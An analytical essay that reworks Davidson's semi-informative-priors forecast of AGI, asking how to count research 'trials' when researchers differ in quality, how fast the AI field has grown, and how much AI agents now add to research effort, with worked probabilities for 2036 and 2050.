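There is little evidence on which model is closest. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the number of US researchers rose sixfold while their average ability fell 49%, which implies a growth exponent of about 0.62. The fall in ability came mostly from the expansion of college education. For a field that recruits existing graduates, the 8% pay gap between people who left research and those who stayed suggests a much higher exponent. If pay is proportional to ability and the leavers are typical of borderline researchers, the exponent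 is about 0.92. However, some people leave research for reasons unrelated to ability, which would make the ability gap look smaller than it is.

Estimating the Pareto index directly is no easier. According to a 2025 paper on productivity beliefs in science, the distribution of productivity across researchers "has remained elusive", a gap the paper tries to fill. Paper counts are a poor substitute because they are probably more unequal than ability. Under Lotka's law, the share of authors with at least n papers falls roughly as 1/n, which is a Pareto index of 1. In the best-first model, that index would make the growth exponent zero, so a field could expand enormously and add hardly any weighted effort. Ability probably has a higher index, and therefore a higher growth exponent.

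### Does Price's law halve the growth of effort?

Price's law seems to give a quick way to derive a growth exponent of 0.5. If half of a field's papers come from a core whose size is the square root of the field's number of authors, perhaps real effort is the size of that core, which grows at half the rate of the headcount.

This does not follow, because Price's law describes how a field's papers are divided among its authors at one moment, not how the total changes as the field grows. Suppose 100 authors write 200 papers, and a core of 10 writes half of them, or 10 each. Later the field has 10,000 authors who write 20,000 papers, and a core of 100 writes half of those, or 100 each. Price's law holds both times, yet output has grown a hundredfold, as fast as the headcount. The core has grown only tenfold, but each of its members writes ten times as many papers.

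A growth exponent of 0.5 requires output per core member to stay fixed as the field grows. In the field of 10,000, the 100 core authors then write 10 papers each, or 1,000 in all. By Price's law the other 9,900 authors also write 1,000 papers between them, about one for every ten people, whereas the 90 authors outside the core in the smaller field wrote slightly more than one each. The assumption therefore implies that the best researchers never become more productive and that the average output of the others falls towards zero. Both might be true in some field, but neither is part of Price's law.

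The inference fails even if only the core's papers matter for AGI. The core's share is always half, so its output grows as fast as total output, and the half cancels out of the trial count just as a constant q does.

Under Lotka's law, with no ceiling on how many papers anyone can write, the author ranked r writes about 1/r as many papers as the most prolific one. Price's law is then nearly exact, since the top 10 of 100 authors write 56% of the papers and the top 100 of 10,000 write 53%. Suppose the field of 10,000 recruited at random from a population with that distribution. Its most prolific author would write about 100 times as much as the most prolific author in the field of 100, and its total output would be 189 times as large. If it had instead taken the best people first from a fixed pool, both fields would have the same most prolific author, and the larger field's total output would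 be only 1.9 times as large.

A survey taken at one date could show the same inequality among researchers in two fields, and the same agreement with Price's law, even if quality-weighted effort had grown faster than headcount in one field and hardly grown in the other. To estimate the growth exponent, a forecaster therefore needs to compare researchers' quality at two or more dates.

### The definitions that Davidson rejected

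The cancellation depends on Davidson defining a trial as a percentage increase in cumulative research. He also modelled two other ways to define a trial using researcher-years, and quality affects each one differently.

In the simplest alternative, every researcher-year is a trial. This is consistent with Jones's equation only if φ is exactly 1. Technology would then grow at a rate of δ · L a year, so each researcher-year would raise it by the same percentage whatever its current level, and would have the same chance of producing AGI. Davidson sees no empirical support for φ = 1.

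This definition puts nearly all the probability into a couple of decades. It also has the odd result that failure never makes the forecaster more pessimistic about the next year. With headcount growing at 11% a year, each year contains about 10% of all the researcher-years up to its end, so under Laplace's prior the chance of success next year settles at about 10%. Davidson notes that even after a thousand or a million years of growing effort without AGI, this forecaster would be as hopeful about the coming year as ever.

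Average quality matters a great deal to such a forecaster. Laplace's two imaginary trials are negligible beside thousands of real ones, so her probability of AGI by 2036 is simply the share of all researcher-years up to 2036 that lie after 2020. At 11% growth the cumulative total multiplies by 5.31 over those 16 years, and the share is 4.31/5.31, or 81%. With a growth exponent of 0.5 the weighted total multiplies by only 2.30, and the share drops to 57%. Her yearly chance drops from about 10% to 5%. (Davidson's own table of results under Laplace's prior has 71% for this definition, which corresponds to steady growth of about 8%.)

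These figures are so high partly because of Laplace's prior. Davidson points out that counting every researcher-year can also make early AGI less likely. If a forecaster sets the first-trial probability so that AGI has a given chance of arriving in the first century, this definition gives the early decades a lower probability than Davidson's preferred definition does, and puts most of the probability near the end of the century.

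The other alternative allows for diminishing returns, but only within a single year. Each 1% increase in that year's headcount is a trial, so a year with L researchers contains ln(L)/ln(1.01) trials. That is 463 trials for 100 researchers and 532 for 200. When headcount grows exponentially, the number of trials per year grows linearly. Davidson thinks the resulting forecasts look plausible, but he can't find a simple connection between this definition and Jones's equation, and he prefers a definition he can derive.

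Weighting exposes another weakness in this way of counting trials. The number of trials depends on the logarithm of L itself, not on a ratio of two totals, so a constant quality weight q does not cancel. Counting every researcher as two would add 70 trials to every year, past and future. The forecast would then depend on whether the reference researcher was a median one or a star, which ought to make no difference.

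The table compares the three definitions using Laplace's prior, which is far too optimistic about AGI but makes the effect of the definition easy to see. The middle row assumes ten researchers in 1956, a number Davidson uses in one of his growth estimates, and counts them as ten units of effort in both columns.

| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, headcount growing at 11% | AGI by 2036, growth exponent of 0.5 |
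|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 81% | 57% |
| A 1% increase in researchers within a year | 30% | 28% |
| A 1% increase in all researcher-years so far | 20% | 20% |

The last row stays at 20% because halving growth reduces past failures and future trials by the same proportion. With Davidson's own first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, the figure would fall somewhat.

One drawback of all three definitions, according to Davidson, is that they ignore the evidence that fast growth in the number of AI researchers provides that earlier research went well. Weighting by quality would not fix this. If able people left other fields because AI had started to work, weighted effort would rise and the forecaster would count more trials, but she would still treat every earlier trial simply as a failure.

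## How many trials have already passed?

The figure of 671 trials between the end of 1956 and the end of 2020 depends on a growth rate of 11%, which comes from a single series. Davidson notes that other ways of measuring the field suggest rates from 3% to 21%.

The number of trials depends only on the total researcher-years by the end of 1956 and by the end of 2020. With steady growth of 11% a year, the total grows about 796-fold over that period, which gives ln(796)/ln(1.01), or about 671 trials. A 10% error in either total changes the count by about ten trials, and a tenfold error changes it by about 230.

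### How fast has the field grown?

In an appendix to his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson lists the growth figures he found. His 11% growth rate comes from the 2019 AI Index, where the paper count rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years. In OECD data, AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten of those years. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018.

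Two more estimates of the field's growth start from the number of researchers. In 2019, 22,400 AI researchers published work, 19% more than the year before. A 2017 study by the Chinese technology company Tencent put the number of AI researchers worldwide at 200,000. If the field had ten researchers in 1956, these figures imply growth of 13% and 17% a year. Davidson also cites an unpublished article by the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks the number of researchers has grown by between 3% and 12% a year.

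The last column of the table gives the calculated number of trials between 1956 and 2020 if each rate had held for the whole period.

| Measure | Years covered | Growth a year | Trials, 1956–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications (OECD), last decade | 2009–2019 | 3% | 190 |
| AI publications (OECD) | 1980–2019 | 9% | 554 |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers (AI Index) | 1998–2018 | 11.4% | 694 |
| Researchers who published in 2019, from 10 in 1956 | 1956–2019 | 13% | 786 |
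| Researchers in Tencent's count, from 10 in 1956 | 1956–2017 | 17% | 1,010 |
| Conference attendance | 2011–2018 | 21% | 1,226 |

The lowest and highest growth rates, 3% and 21% a year, both describe a single recent decade, and neither can have held since 1956. Starting from ten researchers that year, 21% growth would have produced 1.6 million by 2019, eight times as many as Tencent counted, while 3% growth would have produced 64.

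The middle rows have weaknesses too. A count of papers overstates the growth in researchers if the average researcher now publishes more than in 1998, and it leaves out unpublished company research. It also rises when people who used to call their work statistics or signal processing start calling it AI. Conference attendance includes students, recruiters and engineers who come to learn about the field rather than add to it. The estimates based on people depend on a guess of ten researchers in 1956. If there were a hundred, the 22,400 researchers who published would imply growth of 9% a year instead of 13%. These estimates also depend on who counts as a researcher, since Tencent's figure is nine times the number who published.

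Even the paper count is uncertain. The highlights of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) put the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers between 1998 and 2018 at "more than 300%". Taken at face value, that is roughly a fourfold rise, or 7.2% a year, which would mean 446 trials by 2020. Davidson's figures from the same report amount to an 8.6-fold rise. His figures are more plausible because he also records that AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers tripled over the period. If AI papers had only quadrupled while their share tripled, the total number of papers published each year would have grown by just a third in 20 years. An 8.6-fold rise implies that the total nearly tripled, growing by about 5% a year.

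The measures disagree most about the 2010s. The OECD data show growth of 3% a year, but VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research, investment, and impact* (2019) reports that the number of AI papers on arXiv, a website for sharing research papers, increased 20-fold between 2010 and 2019, or 39% a year. Some of that rise must come from researchers who began posting their papers there. A summary of the same AI Index, infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019), gives an expected attendance of 13,500 at the 2019 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. This was up 41% on 2018 and over 800% on 2012, an average of about 37% a year since 2012. It seems safe to conclude that the field grew faster than usual after 2012, but not to say how much faster.

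All of these series stop by 2019, but the missing years make little difference to the number of elapsed trials, because about 671 had already passed by the end of 2020. If the number of researchers kept growing at 11% a year, the six years from then to the end of 2026 added 63 trials, bringing the total to 734. If it stopped growing in 2020, they added 49, and if it grew by 30% a year, they added 93. The total at the end of 2026 is therefore between 720 and 764 for growth rates from zero to 30%.

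Newer measures alone would not settle the matter. Counts of submissions to the main conferences include a rejected paper again each time its authors resubmit it. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies leave out universities, and they rise when a professor takes a company job even though the field has gained nobody. Neither measure includes research done by AI systems. Davidson leaves this out too. He expects researcher numbers to plateau, and acknowledges in a footnote that this assumes AI systems don't add to the effective number of researchers.

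### How fast has the elite grown?

The available measures of elite researchers are poor evidence of how the average quality of AI researchers has changed. Attendance at the top conferences grew by 21% a year while papers grew by 11.4%, which would give a growth exponent of 1.8 if attendance measured weighted effort. But anyone who gets a ticket can attend, so attendance reflects the subject's popularity more than researchers' talent.

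Counting the people who publish at top conferences has a different problem, because the count depends on how many papers the organisers decide to accept. If they accept a fixed share of submissions, the number of these researchers will grow about as fast as the field, and the growth exponent will come out near 1 whatever has happened to quality. If they accept a fixed number of papers, the exponent will come out near 0.

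Citations give a little more information. infoDOCKET reports that China passed the United States in AI papers per year in 2006, but that the "field-weighted citation impact" of American papers was still about 50% higher than that of Chinese papers. This measure divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, type and year, so the world average is always about 1. It can therefore be used to compare groups of papers from the same period, but not to tell whether papers have become better or worse over time.

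Even so, it allows a rough limit on how much a change in where papers come from could have lowered average quality. Suppose every AI paper in 1998 had the American level of impact and every paper in 2018 had the Chinese level. Average impact would have fallen by a third while the number of papers rose 8.6-fold, so the weighted total would have risen 5.7-fold, a growth exponent of 0.81. The real change was smaller, since American and European researchers were still publishing heavily in 2018, so on these figures the exponent would be higher. This calculation leaves out any change in quality within each country. It also treats citations as a fair measure of quality across countries, which they may not be, because researchers tend to cite their compatriots.

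For comparison, Ekerdt and Wu's estimates for all US research imply an exponent of about 0.62, and recruiting the best people first from a fixed pool gives 0.5 when the Pareto index is 2. An exponent between 0.5 and 1 is compatible with this evidence. The table shows how many trials would have elapsed for exponents in this range if headcount grew by 11% a year throughout.

| Measure of effort | Trials, 1956–2020 | Trials, 1956–2026 |
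|---|---|---|
| Headcount (growth exponent 1) | 671 | 734 |
| Growth exponent 0.81 | 545 | 596 |
| Growth exponent 0.62 | 416 | 455 |
| Growth exponent 0.5 | 336 | 367 |
| Elite of fixed size | 418 | 427 |

The elite never grew, yet it has gone through more trials than a field whose weighted effort grew by 5.4% a year. This is because its count of 418 is based on the assumption of almost no earlier work. The starting stock is the elite's first year of work, 1957, and by 2020 the total is 64 times as large. More than half of the 418 trials had passed by the end of 1966, when the elite had done ten years of work, and the six years after 2020 add only nine.

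The result for a fixed elite therefore depends heavily on how much work it had done by 1956. If it had done ten years of work by then, the total would have grown only 7.4-fold by 2020, and 201 trials would have passed instead of 418. Davidson's assumed stock of earlier work for headcount is also about ten years' work at the field's 1956 size, given 11% growth. That is around 100 researcher-years if the field had ten researchers in 1956.

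### Why fewer past failures raise the probability

Each failed trial lowers the estimated chance that the next one will produce AGI. With Davidson's inputs, the chance that the next 1% of research produces AGI was 1 in 1,266 at the start, and it is 1 in 1,937 after 671 failures. If only 210 trials had failed, it would be 1 in 1,476. Counting fewer past failures, with the same number of future trials, therefore raises the probability of AGI by 2036.

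This effect is modest because the 1,265 virtual failures outnumber the 671 real ones. With 168 trials to come and no past failures, the formula gives 168/(1,265 + 168), or 11.7%. Doubling the past failures to 1,342 gives 6.0%.

One way to remove past failures is to give more weight to the founders. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and their contemporaries may have been far better than the average AI researcher today. Suppose a forecaster counts all the work done by the end of 1956 tenfold. The starting total is then ten times as large, so the total in 2020 is only about 80 times the starting total instead of 796 times. That removes about 230 trials and leaves 441. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 8.0% to 8.9%. (It would be 9.0% if the founders' extra work did not also make each future year's contribution a slightly smaller percentage of the total.)

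Giving the founders still more weight soon stops raising the probability, which is 9.6% if their work counts a hundredfold but 7.5% if it counts a thousandfold. At a thousandfold, the founders would have done more than everyone since put together, so the next sixteen years of research would add a smaller percentage to the total. The same calculation applies to the simpler question of whether the field had ten researchers in 1956 or a hundred. Raising the starting stock tenfold has the same effect whether the founders were brilliant or just more numerous than Davidson supposed.

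A later start date also removes past failures. Davidson's date of 2000, when brain-scale computing first became affordable, relies on an estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations per second. If nobody could have built AGI with less, the failures of earlier decades are not evidence of how hard the problem is. About 210 trials remain between 2000 and 2020, and the probability of AGI by 2036 becomes 168/(1,265 + 210 + 168), or 10.2%, compared with Davidson's 10%.

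Research done before 2000 still belongs in the cumulative total, because later researchers built on it. The later start date only means that the forecaster stops counting that research as failed attempts.

Davidson finds that starting the count in 2000 matters more when the first-trial probability is high. With 1/100 a year and 16% growth, it raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 25%. A forecaster with those assumptions would have expected AGI fairly soon, so more than sixty years without it would greatly lower her estimate, and a later start date removes most of that reduction. He sees little reason to start much earlier than 1956, since there were no AI researchers or digital computers before 1940. If the count starts in 1945, the year he gives for the completion of the first digital computer, and growth was already 11% then, the probability by 2036 is 7.6%.

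He keeps his central estimate at 8% instead of raising it to 10%, because he also takes seriously the possibility of 0.5 virtual successes rather than 1, which would lower the estimate to about 6%. He treats the two adjustments as cancelling out.

### A slow start and a surge

The calculations so far assume that the field grew at a constant rate. Davidson concludes in a footnote that uneven growth changes the result "not by too much". He compares a field that grows at 16% throughout with one that grows at 11% until 2020 and at 16% afterwards. The second field has fewer past failures, 671 instead of 955, but also fewer trials ahead, about 207 instead of 239, because its cumulative total grows more slowly than its workforce. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the two effects nearly cancel, and both fields have about a 9.7% chance of AGI by 2036.

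A surge before the forecast begins makes more difference. Suppose the number of AI researchers grew by 8.5% a year until 2012 and then by 30% a year until 2020. The field would end up almost the same size as if it had grown by 11% a year throughout. But a larger share of its work would be recent, and about 577 trials would have passed instead of 671.

The bigger change is in the years after 2020. A field that has always grown by 11% a year has a cumulative total equal to about 9.6 years of work at its current size. After the surge, the total equals only 4.8 years of work, so each new year adds a much larger percentage. Even if growth drops back to 11% in 2021, the field goes through about 20 trials that year instead of 10.5, and 226 from 2021 through 2036 instead of 168. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 8.0% to 10.9%. Fewer past failures alone would raise it only to 8.3%, and the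 extra future trials account for the rest.

If the OECD data are right about the 2010s, the effect is reversed. If growth was 11% until 2010 and 3% over the following decade, the cumulative total in 2020 equals nearly 16 years of work at the field's current size. Even if growth then returns to 11%, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

The table collects these variations, all of which assume 11% growth after 2020 and Davidson's other central inputs.

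| Assumption about the past | Trials, 1956–2020 | Trials, 2020–2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 11% growth | 671 | 168 | 8.0% |
| Work up to 1956 counts tenfold | 441 | 167 | 8.9% |
| Failures count only from 2000 | 210 | 168 | 10.2% |
| 9.8% growth until 2012, then 20% | 626 | 198 | 9.5% |
| 8.5% growth until 2012, then 30% | 577 | 226 | 10.9% |
| 11% growth until 2010, then 3% | 646 | 129 | 6.3% |

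Uncertainty about a single decade thus moves the estimate between 6.3% and 10.9%, more than the founders' weight or the later start date does. A forecaster who uses headcount would learn more from a reliable count of AI researchers in 2010 and 2020 than from any further work on the 1950s.

Weighting by quality reduces the effect of a surge in headcount, because a field that expands quickly may have to take on weaker recruits. With a growth exponent of 0.5, 30% growth in headcount becomes 14% growth in weighted effort, and 8.5% becomes 4.2%. The same history then contains about 275 weighted trials by 2020, compared with 336 under steady growth.

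## How many trials will the coming decades add?

If the number of AI researchers keeps growing by 11% a year, there will be 105 trials between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036, and 252 by the end of 2050. If weighted effort grows half as fast as headcount, the figures are 52 and 126. Davidson did not publish these counts, but they follow from his definition of a trial and his growth rate.

These figures assume that growth never slows and that only people do research. But growth will slow eventually, and AI systems have already begun to do some research.

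### When growth slows

If the number of AI researchers grew 11% a year, it would be 12 times as large in 2050 as in 2026. Research as a whole has grown only 4.3% a year in the United States. If both rates continued, AI's share of all research would rise 4.5-fold by 2050. If that share is a tenth today, it would reach 100% in 2063.

For his projections to 2100, Davidson therefore assumes 11% growth until 2036 and then 4%, roughly the long-run average for US research. This gives 213 trials by 2050 instead of 252.

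The loss is small because trials don't slow down as soon as hiring does. After steady 11% growth, the cumulative total is only 9.6 years of work at the field's current size, so each new year still adds a lot to it. On Davidson's path, the field adds about 10 trials in 2037 and 6 in 2050, and the rate eventually settles at about 4 a year.

The same thing happens if the number of researchers stays constant from the end of 2026. The cumulative total at that point equals 9.6 years of work at that staffing level, so the 1% increase that counts as a trial at first takes 35 days. By the end of 2036 the total is 19.6 years and a trial takes 71 days. By the end of 2050 a trial takes four months. This scenario gives 72 trials by the end of 2036 and 126 by the end of 2050.

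| Growth in headcount after 2026 | Headcount trials by 2036 | Headcount trials by 2050 | Weighted trials by 2036 (exponent 0.5) | Weighted trials by 2050 (exponent 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% throughout | 105 | 252 | 52 | 126 |
| 11% until 2036, then 4% | 105 | 213 | 52 | 114 |
| None | 72 | 126 | 42 | 82 |

A plateau removes about a fifth of the trials by 2036 if trials are measured by quality-weighted effort, compared with nearly a third if they are measured by headcount, because weighted effort was already growing more slowly.

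### Will the average researcher get better or worse?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that total staff at the companies building the most advanced AI systems doubled or tripled every year between 2022 and 2025. These totals include people who do no research. Growth this fast also cannot continue for long, since a company of 5,000 people that doubled every year would have about 5 million after ten years.

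Growth at a few companies is also a poor guide to growth across the whole field. If they employed 5% of all AI researchers and doubled their staff every year for three years, while everyone else grew by 11% a year, the field would grow by an average of 19% a year. But some of their recruits were already doing AI research elsewhere, and hiring them doesn't increase the field's headcount.

Fast hiring temporarily lowers average quality because new people need time to learn the work. In a company that doubles every year, half the staff have been there for less than a year, compared with a tenth in one that grows by 11% a year. If people are half as productive in their first year, average quality is 0.75 in the first company and 0.95 in the second. The difference disappears once hiring slows down.

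A limited supply of talent would have a more lasting effect on researchers' average ability. If AI always recruits the best people left in a fixed pool, and ability has a Pareto index of 2, then with 12 times as many researchers, the last person hired in 2050 would be 29% as able as the last hired in 2026. This model produces the growth exponent of 0.5.

Ekerdt and Wu's estimates for all US research suggest a milder decline in researcher ability, of about 1.2% a year. If the same is true of AI researchers, the field loses a little over one trial a year, which leaves 93 trials by 2036 and 222 by 2050. The growth exponent is then 0.88, compared with 0.62 for all US research, because AI's headcount grows faster and the same yearly fall in ability cancels a smaller part of that growth. The exponent would be lower if ability falls faster when a field expands faster, which Ekerdt and Wu did not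 test.

Better training could raise average quality. If it raised every AI researcher's output by 60%, the low end of the gap that Angrist and colleagues found between economics programmes, the field would eventually gain 47 trials. This is an upper limit, because many AI researchers already have excellent training and the best programmes have few places.

The other is high pay, which could attract able people from physics, mathematics or finance. In the fixed-pool model with an index of 2, a pool three times as large makes a workforce of the same size 73% more able, which eventually adds 55 trials. Both gains happen once, whereas a limited pool lowers average quality for as long as the field grows.

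Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, counting researchers and engineers separately. Those numbers would show whether recent growth came from experienced people or beginners, though they would not measure ability. Until then, an exponent somewhere between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable for the human workforce, and the evidence favours the upper half of that range.

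### Does an AI agent count as a researcher?

AI companies now use their own systems to do part of their research. A forecaster who counts only people will miss this work, but including it requires choosing a quality weight.

There is a good argument against counting AI agents as extra researchers. Researchers have always built tools that made later research faster, and a better microscope does not count as another biologist. In Jones's equation, this help belongs in φ, the effect of past progress on present research. If φ already includes the agents' help, counting them as researchers too would count the same work twice.

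The argument for counting agents is that they do tasks which people used to do, and that a company can buy more of their work by spending more on computing, much as it would hire more staff. Cunningham and colleagues model them in this way. They write the effective number of AI researchers as

N = K × C^γ

where K is the computing power that runs the agents, C is how capable the agents are and γ determines how much capability counts. K plays the part of headcount and C^γ the part of average quality, so N is weighted effort applied to machines.

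The quality term is extremely uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and take γ to be between 0.15 and 0.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. For the same computing power, the newer model would therefore be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks.

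A forecaster can also work backwards from what the companies report. OpenAI published the most detailed figures in September 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked.

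OpenAI's research effort would be 4.1 times what its people supply if an agent-workday counted as much as a human one, and 1.3 times if it counted a tenth as much.

A weight of 1 is clearly too high. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged the results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) concludes that the intern looks more like "a parallel execution layer" around human researchers than an independent scientist. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

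Another approach is to weight agents by what they cost, as Bloom and colleagues do for equipment. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. If a researcher costs the company $3,000 a day, the median researcher's agents add 0.2 of a researcher and the heaviest users' add at least 2.3. But the price of computing falls quickly, so flat spending can buy more agent work every year. A forecaster would have to correct for this, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index that fits AI research.

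Anthropic's main measure is the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the 26% figure in September. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February, and used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

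Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research is more useful than either company's activity figures. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, says AI has made its internal research significantly faster but does not yet believe the work is going twice as fast. This limits the quality weight, because if AI less than doubles the pace of research, agents contribute less than people do. Each of OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would then be worth less than a third of a human workday. This calculation combines figures from two companies, and it treats pace as a measure of effort, which understates the agents' work if a shortage of computing power is holding research back.

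Other evidence points to rapid improvement from a low base:

- **Reproducing papers.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to replicate its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly exhausted the benchmark fifteen months later.
- **Research decisions.** Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.
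- **AI-written research.** They also cite two studies that asked AI to do more of the work. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found in 2025 that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. In 2026 Trehan and Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judgment and execution.

The studies suggest that the quality weight depends heavily on the task, so one number for all agent work will be wrong for most of it. The weight would be close to 1, or higher, for writing and debugging code, and close to 0 for choosing a research programme.

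### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating AI research without any growth in staff or computing power. To test this, they multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the rise in research effort from each extra point of AI capability, and the rise in capability from better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

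They use 1 for the first quantity, since research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the third, based on the historical relation between computing power and capability. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% a point. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, which is 9% a point when spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the staff very probably overestimated. If Claude has less than doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, the gain is below 4.5% a point. But the average covers a period in which agents improved a great deal, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure for the latest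 models to be higher.

This threshold matters for counting trials because Davidson's derivation requires φ to be less than 1. If AI's help with research is included in φ, crossing the threshold pushes φ above 1. Each 1% increase in researcher-years would then raise technology by a larger percentage than the last, so Davidson's unit would no longer represent a constant amount of progress. Below the threshold, his method still works, but the forecaster has to decide how much agent labour to add.

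### If AI multiplies research effort tenfold

Suppose AI gradually multiplies the field's yearly effort by ten between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036, on top of 11% annual growth in the number of researchers. Yearly effort then grows about 40% a year, and the cumulative total rises 9.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold without the AI multiplier. The decade adds 227 trials instead of 105. With a growth exponent of 0.5 for the human researchers, it adds 138 instead of 52.

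The timing of the increase in effort matters nearly as much as its size. If effort jumped tenfold at the start of 2027, the decade would add 298 trials, but it would add only 169 if the jump came at the start of 2036. If effort rose gradually instead, 141 of the decade's 227 trials would come in the last five years.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000. If AI gradually multiplied the whole field's effort a hundredfold by 2036, the decade would add about 400 trials. A more cautious assumption is that all AI research doubles in speed from 2027 and then gets no faster. That would add 155 trials, which is still more than Anthropic's judgment of its own current pace would support.

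Even a tenfold speedup requires agents to take over at least 90% of the work, because the remaining tenth still takes people as long as it did before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. A system that could do 90% of research would also have many of the abilities that define AGI, so the last and busiest years of the tenfold scenario may assume much of what the forecast is meant to predict.

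Another objection is that research needs computing power as well as labour. Researchers have to train models to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. Agents also run on the same kind of chips as the experiments.

This computing power appears to be scarce at OpenAI. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons. The computing used to train models of that class fell by 59% within a week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing to other models. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

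Suppose computing power for experiments only keeps pace with the number of people. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input to research by its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If labour's share is a third, ten times as much labour multiplies total effort by the cube root of ten, about 2.2, and the decade adds 138 trials instead of 227. If labour cannot replace computing power at all, the decade adds 105 trials, the same number as without the agents.

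The supply of AI chips currently grows about 3.3-fold a year, far faster than the number of researchers, so 138 is probably too low while that growth lasts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that limits on electricity or capital, or slow economic growth, could end it. The one study they cite on how well labour can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

The remaining objection is that work yields less when it is done in parallel. A thousand agents built on the same model may try the same ideas, and an agent that finds an improvement another has already found adds nothing. Davidson's reason for leaving duplication out of his calculation does not apply to agents, because the fields he compares AI with had none. If a tenfold increase in effort is worth only its square root, it counts as a 3.2-fold increase, and the decade adds 158 trials.

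| Extra effort from AI by 2036 | Multiplier after the adjustment | Trials, 2026–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 105 |
| Tenfold, limited by both computing power and duplication | 1.5 | 120 |
| Tenfold, limited by computing power | 2.2 | 138 |
| Tenfold, limited by duplication | 3.2 | 158 |
| Tenfold, no limits | 10 | 227 |

Agents may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two processes whose computing costs add up, where AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half the cost, cutting the improvable one to zero only doubles the system's efficiency. Agent labour would then speed up progress only temporarily, and a forecaster should let the multiplier shrink again afterwards.

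Any effort that agents add has a lasting effect, because it makes the accumulated total small compared with current work. If effort rises tenfold by 2036 without limits, and the human workforce then grows by 4% a year with no further help from AI, the field goes through another 193 trials by 2050, for a total of 419 since 2026. That is about twice the 213 on Davidson's path for people alone.

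## What happens to the probability of AGI by 2036 and by 2050?

Suppose nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026. A forecaster who counts every researcher equally gets a 5.0% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If she instead weights researchers by quality, and quality-weighted effort has grown half as fast as headcount, she gets 3.1%.

Both figures use Davidson's central inputs and his formula, which divides future trials by the sum of virtual failures, elapsed trials and future trials. His main researcher-year results cover only the period from the end of 2020 to 2036 and don't adjust for quality, so the probabilities for other cases are calculated rather than taken from his results.

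### One case, line by line

Take the weighted forecast for 2036, made at the end of 2026, with a growth exponent of 0.5.

1. Headcount growing by 11% a year gives ln(1.11)/ln(1.01), or 10.49, trials a year.
2. Weighted effort grows half as fast, which gives 5.24 trials a year.
3. The 70 years from the end of 1956 to the end of 2026 contain 367 trials, all of them failures.
4. The 10 years to the end of 2036 add 52.4 trials.
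5. The first-trial probability of 1/300 a year supplies the usual 1,265 virtual failures.
6. The probability is 52.4/(1,265 + 367 + 52.4), or 3.1%.

For headcount, the last line reads 105/(1,265 + 734 + 105), or 5.0%.

Weighting halves the number of future trials but lowers the probability by only 38%, because it also halves the number of past failures. Weighting only the next ten years and leaving the 734 past failures unchanged would give 2.6%. That would be a mistake unless the forecaster thought quality had held steady since 1956 and was about to start falling.

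By the same calculation, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1 in 192 using researcher headcount, 1 in 312 using quality-weighted effort, and 1 in 370 using calendar years.

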